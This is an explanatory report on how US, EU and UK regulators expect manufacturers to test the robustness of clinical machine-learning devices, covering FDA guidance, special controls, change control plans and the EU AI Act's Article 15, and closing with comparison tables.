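Regulators in the United States and Europe expect manufacturers to show that a clinical model works on the patients and equipment it will be used with. Few of their rules specify a particular robustness test, and almost none set a minimum score. Manufacturers must comply with statutes, regulations and the terms on which a regulator authorized their device, but guidance is only a recommendation. The FDA explains that "should" in its guidance means something is suggested but not required, and that manufacturers may take another approach if it satisfies the law.

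A hospital can use binding rules to learn what a device's label must include, and recommendations to learn which results a manufacturer has probably prepared for the regulator and could share on request.

### How the FDA reviews a model

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. According to FDA's *Classification of the Radiological Machine Learning-Based Quantitative Imaging Software* (2026), any device that was not on sale before May 28, 1976, starts in class III, however low its risk, and needs premarket approval. A manufacturer can file a De Novo request to avoid this. If the FDA agrees, it places the device in class II and sets special controls, which are binding requirements for that type of device.

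Later manufacturers of the same type of device can use the quicker 510(k) route by showing that their product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. AuntMinnie's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* counts at least 255 radiology AI devices that the FDA cleared this way in 2025. An AI device can be equivalent to a device without AI, provided that it has the same intended use and raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness. Because the review compares a model with an existing product, the comparison alone may not reveal a weakness that both share, such as making more errors on images from a certain scanner.

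The FDA can also move devices between classes. In March 2026 it moved optical devices for detecting melanoma and devices that measure the skin's electrical properties from class III to class II (FDA, 2026). Manufacturers of new ones can now file a 510(k) and meet special controls instead of seeking full approval.

### What the draft guidance recommends

The FDA's most detailed advice on testing is in its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices. The guidance was still a draft in October 2026, according to Taylor, and the final version will not be binding either.

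The FDA recommends that manufacturers assess how the model performs under "reasonably foreseeable changes in input data and conditions of use", as appropriate to the risk. It doesn't specify which changes to test, how large they should be, or how much loss of performance is acceptable. A manufacturer could meet this recommendation with a careful test on real scanners or with a few brightened images, and a reviewer would have to judge whether that was enough.

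The FDA advises that, in general, test data should come from sites that played no part in development, and developers should have no access to the data. Relying on a single site is generally not appropriate, and the FDA gives "at least three geographically diverse" US sites or health systems as an example of what may be appropriate. Manufacturers who use foreign data should explain how patients, medical practice and disease prevalence compare with those in the United States.

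Testing at three hospitals is enough to expose a model that fails almost everywhere outside the hospital where it was developed, but it can easily miss a model that fails at a minority of hospitals. If a model works badly at one hospital in five, the chance that three randomly chosen hospitals include none where it works badly is 0.8³, or 51%. With ten hospitals, the chance falls to 11%.

The draft also covers several faults that earlier examples illustrated:

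- **Shortcuts.** The FDA warns that a model may learn to recognise an instrument if all the diseased cases came from it, or a ruler that appears in photographs of melanomas.
- **Test sets that are too clean.** Manufacturers may remove incorrect or incomplete records from training data. They should process test data only in ways that match real use.
- **Adjustment after the fact.** The plan should set out success criteria, the sample size and the analysis in advance. The manufacturer should also explain any difference between the version it tested and the version it sells.
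- **Thresholds and calibration.** The manufacturer should explain how it chose each operating threshold and whether it calibrated the scores.
- **Artificial data.** Anyone who submits generated images or records should explain how they were made and why they are suitable.

The FDA recommends reporting results separately by sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease characteristics, clinical site and equipment, such as the brand of camera. Where relevant, manufacturers should also report results by users' skill level. A subgroup has to be large enough for a statistically reliable result only if the manufacturer makes a specific claim about it. For other subgroups, the FDA asks for "reasonable numbers". If 20 patients with the disease were scanned on one brand of scanner, a sensitivity of 80% would have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. A sample that small can reveal a serious failure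 on that scanner, but not a five- or ten-point drop in sensitivity.

When software advises a clinician, the model's own accuracy may matter less than the accuracy of the clinician and model together. In a reader study, clinicians interpret the same kind of cases with and without the software. The FDA says such studies typically serve as the main evidence for devices that help clinicians interpret images. They can show whether clinicians catch the model's errors, but a study on familiar equipment doesn't show whether clinicians would still catch them after a shift.

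### Duties after a device goes on sale

Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions to the FDA and run a quality system that covers design changes and corrective action. These duties are binding, but they help only if someone recognises a fault.

Active monitoring would help, but it is mostly voluntary. The FDA recommends a plan for detecting missing values, duplicate records, and changes in patient demographics, disease prevalence, inputs and users' behaviour. It generally doesn't require such a plan for a 510(k) unless the special controls for the device type include one. It can create such a control when it grants a De Novo request, or make monitoring a condition of approving a class III device.

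A hospital therefore can't assume that the manufacturer is watching for drift there. It should ask which measures the manufacturer tracks, whether the hospital's data are included, and who will tell staff if performance falls.

### Binding special controls

Special controls make some of these recommendations legally binding for particular types of device. The FDA's June 2026 order covers software that uses machine learning to take measurements from medical images and has a change control plan. The first such product estimates the ejection fraction, the share of blood that a chamber of the heart pumps out with each beat.

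The FDA requires the manufacturer to test this software on data independent of the development data. The test set must include enough cases from important subgroups, including those defined by how the images were acquired, to give a performance estimate and confidence interval for each. The label must describe compatible equipment, the patients on whom the device was validated, and situations in which it may fail, such as poor image quality. The independence requirement is weaker than the draft's recommendation of separate sites, because data from new patients at the same hospital could qualify. The order sets no minimum accuracy and doesn't mention altered images.

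On November 30, 2026, the FDA published two more orders of this kind, which The Priority Review's *FDA actions, week of November 30, 2026* (2026) summarises. One covers software that analyses images from a swallowed camera capsule. The other covers software that predicts how tissue will respond after ablation, a treatment that destroys diseased tissue, often with heat or cold. Both orders put classifications from December 2023 into the Code of Federal Regulations. A tester who looked only in the Code would have missed these requirements for almost three years, so it helps to also check the FDA's original letters to manufacturers.

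The FDA identified three ways in which a failure of the capsule software's algorithm could harm patients: a false alarm, a missed abnormality, or an image assigned to the wrong part of the digestive tract. The safeguards include clinical performance testing.

Special controls differ considerably between device types. Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3* reproduces those for software that diagnoses eye disease from retinal photographs, and Innolitics' *DEN240047* (2025) reproduces those for a model that predicts breast cancer from mammograms. The eCFR, the online edition of the Code of Federal Regulations, includes a rule for MRI measurements of iron in the liver that isn't specific to AI.

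| Type of device | A binding requirement | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Image measurement with a change control plan | Results for subgroups defined by image acquisition | Does the software work on each kind of equipment? |
| Capsule endoscopy analysis | Clinical performance testing | Does it miss disease or raise false alarms? |
| Retinal diagnosis | Documentation of how camera hardware affects performance, with minimum specifications | Which cameras are good enough? |
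| Five-year breast cancer risk | Clinical validation under the expected conditions of use | Does it work in ordinary screening? |
| Liver iron from MRI | Bias, precision, repeatability and reproducibility | Would a second measurement agree? |

The requirement for retinal software comes closest to an equipment stress test, because a manufacturer can hardly justify a minimum camera specification without testing how much worse the software performs on poorer images.

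### Updating a model without a new review

A manufacturer that retrains a cleared model may need a new submission if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since 2022, US law has let the FDA authorize planned changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The FDA's August 2025 guidance recommends that the plan include a description of the changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The protocol covers the new data, the retraining, the performance tests and how users will receive the update.

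Suppose a manufacturer wants its model to work with a new make of scanner. Its plan could require the updated model to detect at least 85% of cases on the new scanner, and its detection rate on the old ones to fall by no more than two percentage points, with fixed sample sizes for both tests. If the update passes, the manufacturer can release it without another submission; otherwise, the old version stays in use. The guidance only recommends how to write a plan, but the limits in an authorized plan are binding, and a change outside them may need its own submission.

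For the image measurement software described above, the FDA also requires manufacturers to document the planned changes and assess their risks. The label must include a version history, the software's current performance and an explanation of how users will learn about updates. Hospitals need this information to know when to repeat their own tests.

A plan has a weakness if the manufacturer tests every update on the same patients. If a useless update has a 5% chance of passing by luck, at least one of ten independent useless updates will pass about 40% of the time. A plan should therefore limit the number of attempts or require fresh test data. It should also require the manufacturer to repeat the stress tests after each retraining.

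### Software outside device review

A 2016 US statute excludes some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device. To qualify, the software must be for health professionals, support their decisions about patients, and let them review the basis of each recommendation so that they don't rely mainly on the software. It also must not analyse medical images or certain signals. A program that matches a patient's record to treatment guidelines and lists the options with reasons may qualify, but a network that detects pneumonia on X-rays does not, because it analyses medical images.

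In January 2026 the FDA updated its interpretation of these criteria without asking for public comment beforehand. Mondaq's *FDA "Cuts Red Tape" On Clinical Decision Support Software*, a law firm's analysis, finds no express change in the agency's approach to AI. The main question is still whether a clinician can understand the basis for a recommendation, whatever technique produced it. However, the firm expects a more permissive policy on wearable device data to put more AI tools outside FDA review. The agency also said it would not enforce the device rules for some software that gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate.

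Letting clinicians review a recommendation does little to protect against distribution shift. A clinician may see that a high lactate value raised a patient's score and find that reasonable, but she can't tell from this that the laboratory's new analyser reads 10% too high or that the model overestimates risk at her hospital. Tools outside device review may therefore need more local validation, since no regulator has asked for any.

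Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, argues that Congress should create a separate regulatory framework for models that academic medical centres develop and use themselves. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that he wants them neither treated as commercial devices nor left unregulated, and that three experts supported the plan. The plan makes sense for models used only where their developers can monitor them, but a model copied to another hospital would face the usual problems of transfer.

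### Generative AI

The draft guidance suits models with defined outputs, such as "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". It is harder to apply to a chatbot because no finite list of cases covers every question users may ask.

In August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper asking for views on how to assess the risks of medical devices that use generative AI, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards. The agency noted that these devices may pose risks that conventional AI devices don't. The paper creates no duties and isn't yet guidance. The public docket received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, which differed widely on how to regulate these products. Taylor reports that the FDA plans to draft guidance on generative AI in fiscal 2027.

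For now, hospitals have to write their own criteria. The robustness specification described earlier is a practical way to do this.

### Europe's robustness law

The European Union's AI Act comes closer than US law to a general legal duty of robustness. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Its main requirements are:

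- The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and the measures used.
- The system must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. Providers can use backups and fail-safe plans to achieve this.
- If a system keeps learning after release, its provider must reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. This is the kind of feedback loop in which successful alerts spoil the data for retraining.
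- The system must resist attempts to manipulate it. Where appropriate, its safeguards must address poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause errors.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act contains no accuracy figures and doesn't prescribe tests. Article 9 requires providers to set their own measures and "probabilistic thresholds", suited to the system's intended purpose, before testing the system against them. Article 10 requires the data to reflect the setting where the system will be used, as far as its purpose demands. A model trained only on data from specialist centres would need further justification before being sold to general hospitals.

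Hospitals also have duties under the Act as "deployers" of high-risk systems. They must follow the system's instructions, monitor its operation and, where they control the input data, ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative. A hospital that changes its laboratory method would therefore share responsibility for the consequences with the manufacturer.

### Overlap with the device regulations

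A medical AI product counts as high-risk under this part of the Act if the EU's device regulations require an outside organisation, called a notified body, to assess it. Most diagnostic software falls into that group. The same body can assess the product against both the Act and the device regulations in one procedure, and manufacturers can keep one set of technical documents.

The device regulations already contain related duties. Software must be repeatable and reliable and must perform in line with its intended use. Manufacturers must support their claims with a clinical evaluation and systematically collect information after the device goes on sale. They must also report a statistically significant increase in certain less serious incidents if it could affect the balance of benefit and risk. Manufacturers could in principle detect drift this way, but only if someone counts the model's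 errors.

The AI Act adds explicit requirements on manipulated inputs, feedback loops and training data. A 2026 amendment postponed the date they apply to medical devices from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028. Until then, the EU's binding robustness requirements for medical AI come mainly from the device regulations.

The duties may change again before they apply. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed revising the device regulations. Under the pending proposal, the AI Act's high-risk requirements would no longer apply directly to medical devices, and the Commission could introduce comparable requirements through the device rules. Supporters see this as a way to avoid duplicate paperwork, but specific duties on robustness and manipulation could become weaker or arrive later, depending on what the Commission adopts.

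Technical standards are meant to spell out what the broad wording of Article 15 requires in practice. Following a standard is voluntary, but a provider that follows one officially recognised under the Act is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC missed their original deadline of April 2025. In October 2025 they adopted faster procedures, aiming to have the main standards available by the end of 2026. Without recognised standards, a manufacturer and its notified body have to agree on what "appropriate" robustness means for each product, and two notified bodies may reach different answers.

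### The United Kingdom and the international principles

Great Britain has no AI-specific device law comparable to Article 15. Medical software falls under the general device regulations, and stricter legal requirements for monitoring devices after sale took effect in June 2025. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) runs AI Airlock, a programme in which manufacturers and regulators examine difficult cases together. In September 2025 the agency set up a national commission to advise on a new framework for AI in health care.

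The FDA, the MHRA and Health Canada published ten principles of good machine learning practice in 2021, and an international forum of device regulators issued its own version in January 2025. The principles recommend representative data, test sets independent of training sets, testing under clinically relevant conditions, monitoring of models in use, and attention to how clinicians and software perform together. They are not binding and specify no sample sizes or pass marks. They are mainly useful as a common outline for preparing similar evidence for several countries.

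### What cleared devices publish

Hospitals can rarely see the full file that a manufacturer sends to the FDA, so they rely on the public summary, which the law requires for most authorizations. The FDA recommends that summaries describe how the model was developed and validated. It also suggests, but does not require, a "model card", a short standard description of the model's uses, performance and limits.

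Published summaries have often fallen far short of this. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker et al., 2025) reviewed public documents for 903 devices. The documents reported a clinical performance study for about 56% of the devices and stated that there had been none for 24%. Fewer than a third of the reported studies gave results by sex, and fewer than a quarter addressed age groups. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) examined summaries for 691 devices. Nearly half did not state the study design, and more than 90% gave no demographic information.

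Most of these devices reached the market before the 2025 draft, so their manufacturers didn't yet have its advice to follow. A missing result also doesn't prove that nobody did the test, since the FDA may have seen it in the confidential file. But a hospital needs a public description of the test population to compare it with its patients.

Even when a summary is detailed, the buyer still has checks to make. FDA's *De Novo Summary (DEN230027)* reports that the training phase for the capsule endoscopy software used data from 2,642 patients at eight institutions in China. Because the summary includes this detail and not just an overall sensitivity, an American hospital has reason to check where the test patients came from, how common bowel disease was among them and whether they used the same capsule.

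A hospital can ask the manufacturer for what is missing. The most useful items are results by site and scanner, the operating threshold, calibration, the number of cases the model couldn't score, and any stress tests. If the manufacturer refuses, the hospital should plan its local validation as if nobody had done those tests.

### Should stress tests have fixed pass marks?

Current rules leave manufacturers to decide which changes are foreseeable and how much loss of performance is acceptable. Regulators could instead require a standard set of stress tests with fixed pass marks. For example, every chest X-ray model might have to keep its sensitivity within three percentage points of the original when images are slightly darker, blurred or rotated.

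The best reason to require a common stress test is that manufacturers have an incentive to choose mild ones. Hospitals can't compare a model that passed a severe brightness test with one that passed a mild test, and small hospitals can't run their own. A common test would also be an easy way to find crude faults, such as a bone-age model's errors on upside-down images.

However, passing a standard test may not show that a model is robust. Developers could train on the required alterations without making their models more robust to anything else, and the evidence that such tests predict performance in real conditions is mixed, as described earlier. A fixed list of alterations could also go out of date as equipment changes.

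A rule that limited how much sensitivity a model may lose would reward manufacturers for running small, uninformative studies unless it also set the sample size or required the whole confidence interval to lie within the limit. Suppose a stress test changes a model's decisions for ten of 200 sick patients, five in each direction. Sensitivity is unchanged, but the margin of error is 3.1 percentage points, so the test can't quite show that the loss is below three points. With 800 patients and the same rate of changed decisions, the margin falls to about 1.6 points.

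Some measures shouldn't have a universal pass mark. With a fixed mark for positive predictive value, the same model could pass in one clinic and fail in another where the disease is rarer. How much loss of sensitivity is acceptable depends on the harm of a missed case, which is far greater for a stroke than for a harmless skin condition.

In October 2025, Harrison.ai asked the FDA to exempt some radiology software for detection, diagnosis and triage from 510(k) review. The FDA's *Medical Devices; Exemption from Premarket Notification* describes this as a request for a partial exemption under certain conditions. Radiology Business' *Radiology artificial intelligence firm asks FDA to exempt certain devices* reports that the company argued US regulation was burdensome and badly suited to fast-changing AI. Exempt manufacturers would have to monitor the software's performance in real use and limit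 where they distributed it.

The American College of Radiology urged the FDA to ensure patient safety and effectiveness as it considered the petition to exempt radiology AI devices. The decision mattered greatly to radiologists because their field accounts for more than 75% of the over 1,000 AI algorithms the FDA has cleared, according to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2026). The FDA denied the petition in April 2026. Its reasons included variable performance, the risk of false results and the limits of monitoring after sale, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*. The matter may not be closed, because the FDA's *CDRH New* lists another Federal Register notice under the petition's title in September.

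The refusal is justified, given the delays and distortions in outcome data described earlier. Monitoring can limit the harm from a faulty model, but only after patients have encountered the fault. When a change is predictable, such as a different scanner, testing before sale leads to less harm.

A better rule than one examination for every model would make certain tests mandatory, require manufacturers to publish the results, and set most pass marks by type of device. The FDA already has the legal means to do this through special controls. For retinal software, it could specify a range of camera quality and a minimum sensitivity across that range. For a model that reads ten blood values, it would be better to test how the model handles different units, missing values and differences between analysers.

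Fixed universal pass marks make sense for a few faults that never have a clinical justification. Software should reject a glucose value in the wrong unit, and it shouldn't describe an image that nobody attached. These requirements don't depend on prevalence, and no hospital benefits from relaxing them. For everything else, a manufacturer should have to justify its pass mark in terms of harm to patients, and hospitals should be able to read that justification.

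### Which rule calls for which test

In the table, "binding" means that a law, a regulation or the terms of an authorization impose the duty. The AI Act entries apply to medical devices from August 2, 2028, unless the pending revision changes them.

| Test or evidence | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Validation on independent data | Binding for some device types through special controls; separate sites and several locations recommended in the 2025 draft | Clinical evaluation binding now; data suited to the setting of use binding under Article 10 of the AI Act |
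| Results by subgroup, site and equipment | Recommended; subgroups by image acquisition binding for image measurement software with a change control plan | No general list of breakdowns; relevant to the binding clinical evaluation |
| Altered inputs and other foreseeable changes | Recommended according to risk, with no set tests | Resilience to errors and faults binding under Article 15; choice of test left open |
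| Repeatability and reproducibility | Recommended where feasible; binding for some measuring devices, such as liver iron MRI | Repeatability and reliability binding now under the device regulations |
| Thresholds and calibration | Explanation recommended | Predefined test thresholds binding under Article 9; accuracy statement binding under Article 15 |
| Stability when the model is rebuilt | Covered only by general advice on the uncertainty of outputs | No specific test |
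| Clinician and model together | Reader studies recommended for many image-reading aids | Depends on the intended use and the claims in the clinical evaluation |
| Deliberate manipulation | Fuzz and penetration tests recommended; general security duties binding for connected devices that meet the legal definition | Protection against manipulated data and inputs binding under Article 15, where appropriate |
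| Tests of a planned update | Format of the plan recommended; limits binding once the FDA authorizes it | The AI Act lets providers of learning systems describe changes in advance for the original assessment |
| Monitoring by the manufacturer | Reports of deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions binding; active monitoring recommended unless a special control or approval requires it | Surveillance after sale binding now; further monitoring binding under the AI Act |
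| Monitoring by the hospital | Not covered by the FDA's draft, which addresses manufacturers | Binding under the AI Act for hospitals that use high-risk systems |
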